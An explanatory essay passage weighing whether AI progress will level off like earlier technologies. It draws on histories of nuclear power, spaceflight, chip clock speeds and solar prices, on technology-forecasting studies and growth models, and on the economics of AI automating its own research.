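Most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plant, so construction delays make it much more expensive. Suppose a utility spends a reactor's budget evenly over the construction period and borrows the money at 10%. Interest adds about a quarter to the cost if construction takes five years and about four-fifths if it takes twelve, before counting the wages of idle workers. Changing safety rules caused some of the delays, because builders had to alter half-finished plants. Gielecki and Hewlett report that after the partial meltdown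 at Three Mile Island in 1979, regulators also required changes to plants that were already running.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island can't explain why U.S. reactor orders stopped, since the last one came in 1978. Regulation is still part of the explanation, but its effect is hard to separate from that of cost because much of it raised utilities' costs. Builders can also finish reactors much faster than in the worst cases. Of the reactors that joined the grid in 2025, one in China took 62 months to build and one in India took 163, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). The association attributes China's speed to building standard designs one after another.

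Nuclear power's share of world electricity peaked at 17.5% in 1996 and is now about 9%. Even so, reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, because operators now run them much more of the time. The average reactor delivers 84% of what it would produce at constant full power, while American reactors seldom reached 60% in the 1970s and early 1980s. The number of reactors fell from 438 in 2002 to 404 at the start of 2026, as RenewEconomy reports. According to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025), the world opened 104 reactors and closed 101 over two decades. China opened 51 of those and closed none, so closures in the rest of the world outnumbered openings by almost two to one.

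### Crewed spaceflight

In August 1969, two weeks after the first Moon landing crew came home, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun presented a plan to land people on Mars in August 1982. Pan Am, then America's best-known airline, kept a waiting list for flights to the Moon, which more than 90,000 people joined. Twelve astronauts walked on the Moon between 1969 and December 1972, and nobody has done so since.

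Spaceflight is expensive because a rocket has to lift the fuel it will burn later. The Saturn V weighed about 3,000 tonnes on the launch pad, and the capsule that brought three people back weighed about 5 tonnes. But the Apollo programme showed that a government could afford this if it wanted to enough, and the American government wanted to beat the Soviet Union. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at over 4% in 1966, three years before the landing, and fell to about 1% by 1975. It is now less than half a percent. NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, although it already had rockets for two of them.

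NASA hoped that the reusable Space Shuttle would reduce the cost of spaceflight, and planned for about 50 flights a year. The most it flew in a year was nine, in 1985. The Shuttle needed a large permanent workforce no matter how rarely it flew, which made each flight expensive, at about $1.5 billion on average over the whole programme. Few customers wanted more flights at that price. Accidents destroyed two of the five orbiters that flew in space, killing all fourteen people aboard, and NASA retired the rest in 2011.

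About ten people are usually in orbit, aboard the International Space Station and a Chinese station. In April 2026 four astronauts flew around the Moon on NASA's Artemis II mission, the first to travel that far since 1972, and NASA hopes to land a crew in 2028. Satellites have been much more successful than human spaceflight. More than 10,000 working satellites circle the Earth, and putting a kilogram into orbit on a SpaceX Falcon 9 costs about a twentieth of what it cost on the Shuttle. Phone companies, broadcasters, armies and internet customers pay for satellites, but nobody has found a comparable reason to pay for sending people to Mars.

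### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 25 million steps a second (25 megahertz) in 1989 and 3.8 billion (3.8 gigahertz) in 2004, so the speed doubled about every two years. When Intel launched the Pentium 4 in 2000, it expected the design to reach 10 gigahertz eventually, but in 2004 it cancelled a 4-gigahertz version. The fastest desktop chips today run at about 6 gigahertz in short bursts, compared with the several thousand they would have reached at the old pace.

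The obstacle was heat. The power a chip uses to switch its transistors is roughly

*P* = *CV*²*f*

where *C* is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge each switch has to move, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock speed. In 1974 the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink everything together. If they divide every length and the voltage by *k*, capacitance falls by a factor of *k* and the square of the voltage by *k*². Smaller transistors can also switch *k* times as fast. Each transistor then uses *k*² times less power, and *k*² times as many fit in the same space. So every square centimetre gives off the same heat as before, while the chip runs faster.

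This stopped working around 2005, because engineers couldn't lower the voltage much further. At low voltages a transistor never quite turns off, so current leaks through it constantly. By the same calculation, if the voltage stays fixed, each smaller transistor uses as much power as the old one, and *k*² times as many fit in a square centimetre. Each generation of chips typically shrank lengths by a factor of about 1.4, so the heat from each square centimetre would double every couple of years. Holding the clock speed steady helps, but heat still rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation.

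Patrick Gelsinger, a senior Intel engineer, warned in 2001 that if trends continued, chips would give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor by 2005 and a rocket nozzle by 2010. Manufacturers changed course and put several processors on each chip, which do more work at the same clock speed if programmers can divide the job between them. Chips kept getting faster at tasks that divide well, such as drawing images and, later, training AI.

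### How far these plateaus were from physical limits

Earlier technologies fell short of their forecasts for four kinds of reasons: physical law, cost, safety and regulation, and weak demand. Each case involves more than one.

| Measure | Levelled off at | Evidence that more was possible | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner speed | About 560 mph | Concorde flew at 1,350 mph, and the X-15 rocket plane reached 4,520 mph in 1967 | Cost, weak demand at the price, noise rules |
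| Nuclear share of world electricity | 17.5% | France got nearly 80% of its electricity from reactors in the mid-2000s | Construction cost, regulation, slower growth in demand |
| Distance people travel in space | The Moon | A cosmonaut spent 437 days in orbit, longer than a flight to Mars takes | Weak demand, cost |
| Processor clock speed | About 4 to 6 gigahertz | Hobbyists have passed 9 gigahertz by cooling chips with liquid helium | Heat, cost of cooling |

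Physical law comes closest to fully explaining why processor clock speeds stalled, but even there the limit was how much heat an ordinary fan could remove. Airliners could fly faster than 560 mph, but drag made higher speeds expensive and too few people would pay for them. A physical obstacle can therefore stop a technology long before it reaches a physical maximum, and whether it advances further depends on how much the next improvement is worth to someone.

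That makes it harder to tell whether these plateaus are permanent or temporary. A limit set by the speed of light is permanent, but one set by price can lift when costs fall or a customer appears. China's reactors and the return to the Moon may be early examples, though a fifty-year delay is still long enough to make a forecast wrong.

### Where the limits gave way

Engineers have also got past limits that experts took seriously. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, continued to hold after many predictions that it would end. In the early 1980s many engineers doubted that light could print features much smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. Manufacturers did so by using shorter wavelengths, putting water between the lens and the chip to sharpen the focus, and printing fine patterns in several passes. When transistors leaked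 too much current, manufacturers changed the insulating materials and then the transistor's shape.

Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nvidia's Blackwell, an AI chip from 2024, has 208 billion. That is about 26 doublings in 53 years, or almost exactly one every two years. Blackwell joins two pieces of silicon, though, and counting only one would remove a doubling. Forecasts based on this trend, known as Moore's law, have also done well. In a test described in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, researchers fitted the law to data up to 2014, and every count from the next four years fell within the range they predicted.

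When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Moore's law dead in 2022, he meant that chipmakers could no longer offer twice the performance for the same money on the old schedule. He had a point, and the doublings have also taken a growing research effort. But transistor counts kept rising on the same chips after clock speeds stopped increasing.

Solar power is an even clearer case. Farmer and Lafond give the price of a solar module in 1956 as $256 per watt of capacity, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 the price was 82 cents, about 1/2,330 of the 1956 price. Prices had fallen by roughly 10% a year since 1980.

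Economists usually describe this with a learning rate, the percentage by which the price falls each time total production doubles. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed the idea in 1936. The price is proportional to *x*^(−*w*), where *x* is total production so far, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−*w*). If total solar production doubles about every three years and prices fall by 10% a year, each doubling cuts the price by about a quarter. Most published estimates are closer to a fifth.

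Silicon became scarce in the 2000s, and solar prices rose for several years. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, noted that industry experts expected the rise to be a brief departure from the trend. The experts were right. New silicon factories opened and prices fell steeply. By 2025 Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for roughly 10 cents a watt. Farmer and Lafond's method, starting from 2013, gives a central forecast for 2025 of about 25 cents, with a 95% range from about 5 cents to $1.27. Prices fell faster than the trend but stayed within the range.

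Solar modules and nuclear reactors both produce electricity, and both came into use in the 1950s. How they are made probably accounts for much of the difference. Factories produce huge numbers of identical solar cells, so a manufacturer can try an improvement and see the result within months. A reactor is a large construction project that may take ten years, so lessons from mistakes come slowly, and many of the builders have retired by then. Governments also kept the solar market growing with subsidies while modules were still expensive.

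The price of DNA sequencing fell even faster. Reading a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001. Laboratories then switched from machines that read DNA a few strands at a time to machines that read millions at once, and the cost fell to about $1,200 by late 2015 and $500 by 2022. If it had halved every two years, like the cost of computing in the popular version of Moore's law, it would still have been over $60,000 in 2022. But the decline slowed once the new machines had delivered most of their savings, and the cost then took about five years to halve.

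### How typical are these cases?

These seven histories can't establish how often trends stall, because some are famous for their outcomes, such as Concorde for failing and Moore's law for continuing. A writer could cite flying cars and Moon bases to argue that progress always hits limits, or chips and solar panels to argue the opposite. A fair estimate needs a sample of technologies chosen without regard to how they turned out.

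The best tests of technology forecasts come from researchers connected with the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, who built a database of technology costs. Nagy and colleagues took 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, that had at least ten unbroken years of data on both price and production. They fitted six formulas to the data up to a past date, then checked the forecasts against what happened. Wright's law, in which costs fall as cumulative production grows, did best. A generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, came close behind. The two performed alike because production tends to grow exponentially, and when it does, both formulas predict the same fall in costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reported a later test in which Wright's law was again only slightly better. Forecast errors varied about ten times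 as much between technologies as between formulas.

Farmer and Lafond used a simpler method on 53 technologies. They calculated the average rate of change over five years, assumed that it would continue, and made 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. Their model predicts that the average squared error will grow in proportion to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

where *τ* is how many years ahead the forecast looks and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to make it. The *τ* alone represents unpredictable good and bad years, which add up over time. The other term comes from misjudging the underlying rate, a mistake that gets worse the further ahead one looks. With five years of data, a typical error ten years ahead is about five times as large as one a single year ahead. At twenty years it is about nine times as large. The errors in the real forecasts grew at very nearly the predicted rate.

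Farmer and Lafond found that sudden changes of trend occurred, but weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. For forecasts more than eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied, though they had less data at that range. However, the 2024 review describes a comparison of expert judgment and cost curves for six energy technologies, in which every method tended to underestimate progress.

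This is good evidence that steady improvement is common, but the sample makes it look more common than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because their costs hadn't clearly fallen. Most of the 13 were commodities such as petrol, sugar and maize, but one was nuclear electricity. They judged this from each technology's full history, so a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to leave nuclear power out. Technologies that companies abandoned within a few years never entered the database, because they left too little data.

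The Santa Fe studies also measure cost, while many famous disappointments were in performance. If the cost of an airliner seat fell for sixty years, the airliner would look like an unbroken success in such a database, even if it never got any faster.

Technology can also advance faster than past trends suggest. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for inventions that delivered more than a century of progress at the previous rate in a single step. It found ten clear examples. The first transatlantic telegraph cable matched about 2,000 years of earlier progress in the speed of sending a message across the ocean, and nuclear weapons matched about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. Of the 38 trends the group examined, 12 contained at least one such jump.

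The true proportion of trends with large jumps must be lower, since the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) describes collecting around ninety suggestions, many from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora. Even in this sample, 18 of the 38 trends, including the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, had no jump worth ten years or more of progress.

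## Does the record of earlier technologies apply to AI?

People who cite Concorde or nuclear power against predictions of a singularity are arguing from precedent. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Technologies that improve quickly level off in the end, often far short of any physical maximum, because of cost, regulation or weak demand.
2. While a technology is still improving, well-informed people extend the curve and miss the coming plateau.
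3. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.
4. So AI will probably level off before it does what the full prediction requires.

The first two premises are often true, although Moore's law and solar power outlasted many predictions of their end. But they don't establish the conclusion by themselves. Nearly everyone accepts that AI will level off some day, and a plateau contradicts the prediction only if it comes early enough. The history of aircraft can't show where AI will level off unless AI is like aircraft, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise.

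### What AI has in common with the old cases

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) describe a forecast of unbounded progress that predates AI. In the 1900s, the American historian Henry Adams noticed that the world's coal output had been doubling about every ten years. He built a "Law of Acceleration" on this, extended it to human thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. At the rate Adams saw, coal output would have grown about 4,000-fold from 1900 to 2020, but it grew roughly tenfold.

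Forecasting from the steepest curve makes disappointment likely, because a curve is often steep thanks to unusually good conditions that won't last. Adams chose coal because it was rising fast. Similarly, forecasters in the 1960s focused more on airspeed than on ticket prices, and chipmakers in 2000 focused on clock speed. Many AI forecasters now focus on METR's time horizon, which has risen faster than AI's success on companies' own work.

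AI, like airliners and reactors, also depends on outside support, including chips, power stations, investors and official permission. However, the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* (2025) argues that AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own, whereas electricity required new wiring in every building. That removes one obstacle to using AI, but companies still have to build data centres.

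Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake of predicting plateaus too early. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, collects examples. United Nations demographers kept expecting falling birth rates to flatten out, and energy forecasters kept expecting the same of solar installations. Modis, Kurzweil's critic, fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at about 92% today.

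The essay reasonably argues that anyone who expects AI to stop at a particular level should be able to name what will stop it there. With jet engines, a good engineer could have worked out how fast the best ones would go, and a good economist could have seen that no government would pay for the next kind.

### Machines that improve machines

AI already helps to build better AI and better AI chips, whereas no jet engine ever designed a better jet engine. The Centre for Future Generations considers this a basic difference between AI and earlier technologies. If so, the technologies that plateaued in the past lacked the main thing that speeds up AI's progress.

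Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that AI differs so sharply from earlier technologies. In a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects a sudden intelligence explosion, Hanson described cycles in which one tool helps people improve a second, the second a third, and the third the first. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades. These cycles helped the economy grow without setting off such an explosion.

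But people did most of the thinking in all those cycles, so the cycles could go no faster than engineers could think. Hanson accepts something close to this in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). He writes that machines have taken over some tasks for centuries, which has usually made the remaining human tasks more valuable. If machines could do most mental tasks, few human tasks would be left to slow the cycles down.

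The objection is therefore only as strong as the first of the four claims, that AI will automate AI research. As long as people choose the experiments and judge the results, AI is a very good version of the software that chip designers already use, and the precedents apply. If AI did those jobs too, no earlier technology would be a close match. Even then, the loop might fade out, depending on the mathematics of self-improvement.

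### The brain as an existence proof

In 1969 nobody knew whether a cheap supersonic airliner was possible, but human-level intelligence is known to be possible because billions of people have it. No physical law requires a power station to run it, either. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip draws around 1,000.

Some philosophers reply that intelligence is biological and that no machine can have it, a view Fisher and Severini attribute to John Searle and Colin McGinn. This matters less here than it might seem to, because the four claims are about whether AI can do things such as design better chips, not whether it understands them. Williams, although a sceptic, won't assume that human abilities depend on mysterious mechanisms that machines couldn't copy.

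A better reply is that an existence proof doesn't show when something will be built. People could always see from birds that something heavier than air could fly, but they didn't build a working powered aeroplane until 1903. Likewise, the brain doesn't show that today's methods can reach human level or that anyone can afford the attempt.

The record of earlier technologies also doesn't show how far above human level a machine could go. The comparison with birds gives some support to those who expect AI to go well past that level, since aeroplanes overtook birds in level flight within about ten years and kept getting faster. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that AI progress will level off eventually but sees no compelling reason to put the ceiling "just before the AI reaches human level". Brains have to fit inside skulls, and Fisher and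 Severini note that transistors switch tens of millions of times faster than neurons. This makes a ceiling exactly at human level look like a coincidence, unless AI depends on human examples to learn from and runs out of them at that level.

### Growth has sped up before

If the record contained only plateaus, a lasting acceleration would be unprecedented. But farming and industry each raised the long-run growth rate of the whole economy. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled two million years of world output as a few "growth modes", each growing exponentially at its own rate. He joined an old mode *x* to a new mode *y* with

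output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

where *a* sets how abruptly the new mode takes over. If *a* is 1, the two simply add up. A large *a* gives a sudden switch, and an *a* near zero gives a very slow one. In a revision from 2000, the best fit had three modes.

| Mode | Output doubles every | Largest part of output from | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
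| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

Farming took over abruptly, with *a* at 2.4, probably because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. Industry took over gradually, with *a* at 0.094, because it also made farming more productive. The model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

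Each mode grew over a hundred times as fast as the one before. Another jump of that size would make the world economy double about every two weeks. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson used rounder figures, with the economy doubling every 250,000 years, then every 900, then every 15, so growth sped up about 250 times and then about 60 times. He gave the next doubling time as a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by those two ratios gives about three weeks to three months.

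The forecast depends heavily on the equation. When Hanson added the modes together, he needed four to fit the data nearly as well. In the extra mode, which came between farming and modern industry, the economy doubled every 58 years. This split one huge jump in the growth rate into two smaller ones. If the next jump matched the smallest one, the economy would double every four years, or grow about 19% a year, which falls short of explosive growth.

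The three-mode version has also matched actual growth poorly since he published it. It treats the transition to industry as unfinished, which implies that the world economy would grow by 5 to 6% a year around 2020 and faster after that. Actual growth has been about 3%.

The data are weak too. Everything before 10,000 BC rests on two population estimates, and output for most of history is calculated from population. In the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one participant who had built such a model doubted that "fancy math" on data this bad gives more insight than informal argument. Hanson tested his own model on data up to 1900 and found that it put the industrial transition forty years too late, so he trusts its dates less than its growth rates. In the final version, Hanson (2000) claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" another growth mode within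 a century.

The breaks in growth are much better established than the equation. They show that a plateau in one technology after another doesn't rule out a change in the whole economy's growth, but not that AI will cause the next break. Hanson expects a new mode to begin as a small part of the economy that already grows at the new rate, as scientific journals did from about 1750, when they doubled every 15 years while world output took about a century to double. AI companies' revenue might be such a part today. He adds that fast-growing parts almost always slow down once the size of the surrounding economy limits them.

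### Which comparison to use

Breaks in growth have happened only twice in the last twelve thousand years, which suggests that another this century is unlikely. But they have come after every seven to nine doublings of output, and the industrial economy has already had about ten, so another is overdue if time is measured in doublings. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. An estimate from past cases depends on which cases are counted as similar, and that choice can't be made from the cases alone.

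AI belongs to several classes of earlier development at once, and each suggests a different future. If it is like aircraft, its performance will rise for a few decades and then level off when buyers no longer think further improvements are worth the price. If it is like electricity or the computer, it will spread through the economy over decades and hardly change the world's growth rate. Hanson points out that no single technology, including the computer, visibly changed world growth between 1950 and 2003. If AI is like the appearance of human intelligence, growth could become many times faster. The largest animal brains had been doubling in size every 34 million years, and the human economy that followed doubled about 150 times as fast, although brain size and economic output are very different measures.

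AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether to give more weight to the long acceleration or to the recent stagnation. Williams starts from the broadest class, predictions of extraordinary events, most of which don't come true. He thinks this puts the burden of evidence on those who expect a singularity, but he doesn't consider it conclusive.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* tries to forecast AI progress without choosing a reference class of earlier technologies. If nothing is known about a trend except that it has lasted *T* years, the chance that it lasts at least *s* more is *T*/(*T* + *s*). Dating the current era of AI from 2019 gives a trend of seven years, with a 22% chance of ending within the next two. But this method requires choosing a starting date instead, and that choice affects the result. Measured AI progress sped up in early 2024, and a trend that has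 lasted three years has a 40% chance of ending within two.

Even a close comparison can mislead. Software companies usually grow quickly and then slow down within a year or two of finding a popular product. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* reports that Anthropic's revenue instead grew by about 800% in 2025 and then tripled in a single quarter of 2026. Revenue doesn't measure capability, so this growth doesn't put AI in the same class as human intelligence, but it does suggest caution about grouping AI with software.

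It helps to ask why each earlier technology turned out as it did. Airliners stopped getting faster because of the cost of extra speed. Whether AI is like an airliner therefore depends on what the next improvement costs and who wants it, which we can check against evidence. *My AI Opinions* (2026), also from Astral Codex Ten, takes the simpler approach of spreading its forecast over a wide range of dates. It gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs an even chance of arriving by 2034 and a 25% chance of arriving after 2045, partly in case AI turns out to be a normal technology.

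### How high would the plateau be?

A technology can transform an activity even if its performance plateaus, as airliners changed travel even though they stopped getting faster. People who argue from precedent often confuse a plateau with a failure to transform. The blogger thezvi, in *The Three AI Pills* (2026), thinks AI would be "Internet big" even if it never improved again.

That would be a large change, but the internet did not bring explosive growth. If AI plateaus, the level it reaches will determine how much of the full prediction fails.

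| Claim | It fails if AI levels off |
|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | below the point where it can choose experiments and judge results without people |
| AI capability runs away | before that point or soon after it |
| Science and technology accelerate | below the level of a capable researcher in most fields |
| The economy and the physical world are transformed | while people still have to do a substantial share of the work |

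If AI stopped improving at today's level, the first two claims would be wrong, since people still direct AI research. The third would probably be wrong too, except in mathematics and programming, where progress might stay fast for years as people learned to use existing AI.

If AI levelled off at the ability of a good human professional, companies could still run millions of copies, so AI could automate its own research and speed up the rest of science without ever becoming superhuman. There would be no runaway, but Hanson's route to explosive growth would remain possible, because it requires only cheap, plentiful machines that match people at most important mental tasks. Physical work might still hold the economy back. If AI and robots did nine tenths of all work and the economy needed the last tenth in fixed proportion, output could rise only about tenfold, which equals nearly nine years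 of growth at 30%.

Sceptics can refute every claim only if AI stops improving before it reaches the level of a good professional, or if some other limit applies, such as slow experiments. The record of earlier technologies gives no particular reason to expect AI to stop that low.

### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini think the dispute has more to do with history than with technology. They divide its participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't, with strong and weak forms of each. Vinge is a strong transformationalist because he considered the change inevitable, while Bostrom is a weak one because he considers it likely. Modis is a weak skeptic. He also predicts the distant future from long curves, but he chooses different ones. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone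 can usefully predict technology that far ahead.

The study traces the split to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether progress will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. In its account, the third depends on whether innovations multiply faster than bottlenecks, which would lead to a singularity, or more slowly, which would lead to stagnation. Fisher and Severini hold that science cannot prove an answer to any of the three, and that transformationalists carry the heavier burden because they need a favourable answer to all of them.

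Their account explains why Kurzweil and Modis could look at much the same milestones and disagree for twenty years. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz likewise names historical perspective as one reason people differ over AI's dangers. But thezvi traces most sincere disagreements to what people expect future AI to be able to do, and those expectations are partly testable. Whether innovations outpace bottlenecks is testable too. Economists already measure how much research each advance takes, and one study that Fisher and Severini cite found that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

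Evidence has changed some people's minds about what AI can do. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to be hard for AI, and Centre for Future Generations quotes him as saying that he had to change his view of AI's abilities after an OpenAI model scored 75.7% on them. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, once expected machines to take 30 to 50 years to pass human intelligence and later said it might take as few as five. Both could still doubt that economic change will follow.

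Transformationalists should become more skeptical if scores stay flat for several years despite growing computing power, or if AI does all of a laboratory's research without speeding it up. Skeptics should become less skeptical if progress on a fixed measure keeps accelerating after people are no longer involved. The strong positions are harder to shift. Vinge wrote in 1983 that nobody could yet predict how the singularity would come about and that this was "not important", so the failure of any one route would not have counted against him. A bad result would not count against someone who rejects all long-range prediction, either. Forecasts with dates are easier to check. Kurzweil has made them, and so has the economist Daron Acemoglu, a leading skeptic, who predicted only modest effects for the ten years from 2024.

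## Could AI that improves AI set off a runaway?

Suppose AI did all the work of AI research, including choosing the experiments and judging the results. Better software would provide more and better AI researchers, which would then improve the software again. But each round would use up some of the easier improvements, leaving harder ones. Progress would accelerate only if research effort grew fast enough to make up for the added difficulty.

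Economists describe this race with a kind of equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general. For AI, let *A* be software efficiency and *R* be research effort. If *A* doubles, a developer needs half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Then

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^*a* × *A*^(−*b*)

where *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* shows how much extra research effort helps. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if researchers duplicate each other's work, it is lower. The exponent *b* shows how much harder ideas become to find. If it is 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the pace at which the same researchers can make further progress.

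While people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. A fixed team would progress more and more slowly, so companies have to keep hiring to maintain the pace. If AI does the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling software efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, assuming that whatever reduces the computing needed to train a model also reduces the computing needed to run it. *R* then rises in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*a*−*b*), so growth speeds up if *a* is larger than *b*. Economists usually express this as a ratio, *r* = *a*/*b*, called the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and a fully automated loop accelerates if *r* is above 1.

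If *b* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before:

| *r* | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times the last | 5.8 times the first | 7.7 times the first |
| 1 | same as the last | 10 times the first | no finite time |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times the last | 30 times the first | no finite time |

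Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first took six months, all ten would take just under three years at an *r* of 1.2 and about fifteen years at 0.7.

Even a loop that fades could produce a few years of much faster progress, because automation would suddenly increase research effort at the start. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a developer could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If this made progress ten times as fast at first, a doubling would take 18 days instead of six months. With an *r* of 0.7, the pace would fall back to its old level only after about eleven doublings, which would take roughly two years instead of the five and a half needed at the old pace.

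### Where a runaway would stop

The equation treats *b* as constant, so improvements get harder to find but never run out. In practice, any task needs some minimum amount of calculation. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no rewriting can more than double its speed. As software neared these limits, each further improvement would take longer than the equation predicts, and growth would level off.

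An *r* above 1 therefore means only that growth would accelerate for a while. If software could become at most eight times as efficient, the runaway would end after three doublings.

Nobody knows how far AI could improve before reaching a limit. One estimate starts from the human brain and applies the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe the best balance between the size of a language model and the amount of data used to train it. By that standard, the brain is much too large for its few decades of experience, and an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), the researcher James Tillman explains why he doubts this estimate. Some doubt seems reasonable, since researchers fitted the laws to language models, and a honeybee-sized brain that learns for a million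 years is far outside the range of that data.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden, two of the people most closely associated with the idea of a runaway, expect a burst of limited size. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) combines their estimates of the initial jump, the value of *r* and the distance to the ceiling, with *r* ranging from 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed that there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress in that time.

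### How much harder do ideas get?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing each technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites their finding that research productivity for computer chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept chips improving at the steady rate of Moore's law by increasing its research effort about eighteen-fold.

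Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He adds that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

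This shows that *b* is above zero, but a runaway depends on *r*. An eighteen-fold increase in research is about four doublings. Over the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That makes *r* about 5 for chips, so *r* can be well above 1 even when ideas are getting much harder to find. This doesn't mean chips could have set off a runaway, because they weren't doing the research and each generation needed new factories.

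The same caution applies to Garicano and Imas, who wrote in November 2026 that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. This makes a runaway less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find, but how much less depends on how quickly they get harder to find.

Eth and Davidson estimated *r* for AI more directly. When progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They took efficiency growth from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. Software efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which puts *r* above 1.

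Counting only people probably makes *r* too high. AI researchers have also had far more computing power for experiments every year, which must explain some of the progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) account for this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They estimate that software efficiency triples each year, and that staff and experimental computing power have each roughly tripled each year too. That gives an *r* of 1, on the border between acceleration and fading.

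### Is the loop already strong enough?

A value of *r* describes what would happen if AI did all the research. AI now does only part of the work, so Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and researchers, also ask how much each improvement in AI adds to research effort. They measure improvement in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A developer gains one ECI point by making its software about 15% more efficient. If *r* is 1, that point has to add at least 15% to research effort for the loop to sustain itself. If it adds less, each improvement provides only part of the added research effort needed for the next one.

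Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much each point adds to productivity by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported becoming about four times as productive with AI, although the economists think this is very likely an overestimate. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. By this calculation, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, though the economists expect the figure to keep rising as models take over more research.

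The result is less secure than it looks, because published estimates of software progress differ widely. Putting some of them into the same calculation, and leaving the growth of research effort unchanged, moves the threshold a long way:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Implied *r* | What one ECI point must add to research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold, for small models | 0.4 | 42% |
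| 2.5-fold, for the largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold, the figure Cunningham and colleagues use | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold, for all techniques together | 2.1 | 7% |

If the highest estimate is right, 9% per point would already be enough. So the calculation can't rule out that AI has crossed the threshold, but it shows which numbers matter most.

Naam is more sceptical. He calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, let alone run away. On the figures from Cunningham and colleagues, it would have to be less than twice as strong. The fourfold productivity figure could explain much of this gap. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. Using those figures instead, the loop would need to be roughly three and a half to seven times as strong, which overlaps with Naam's range.

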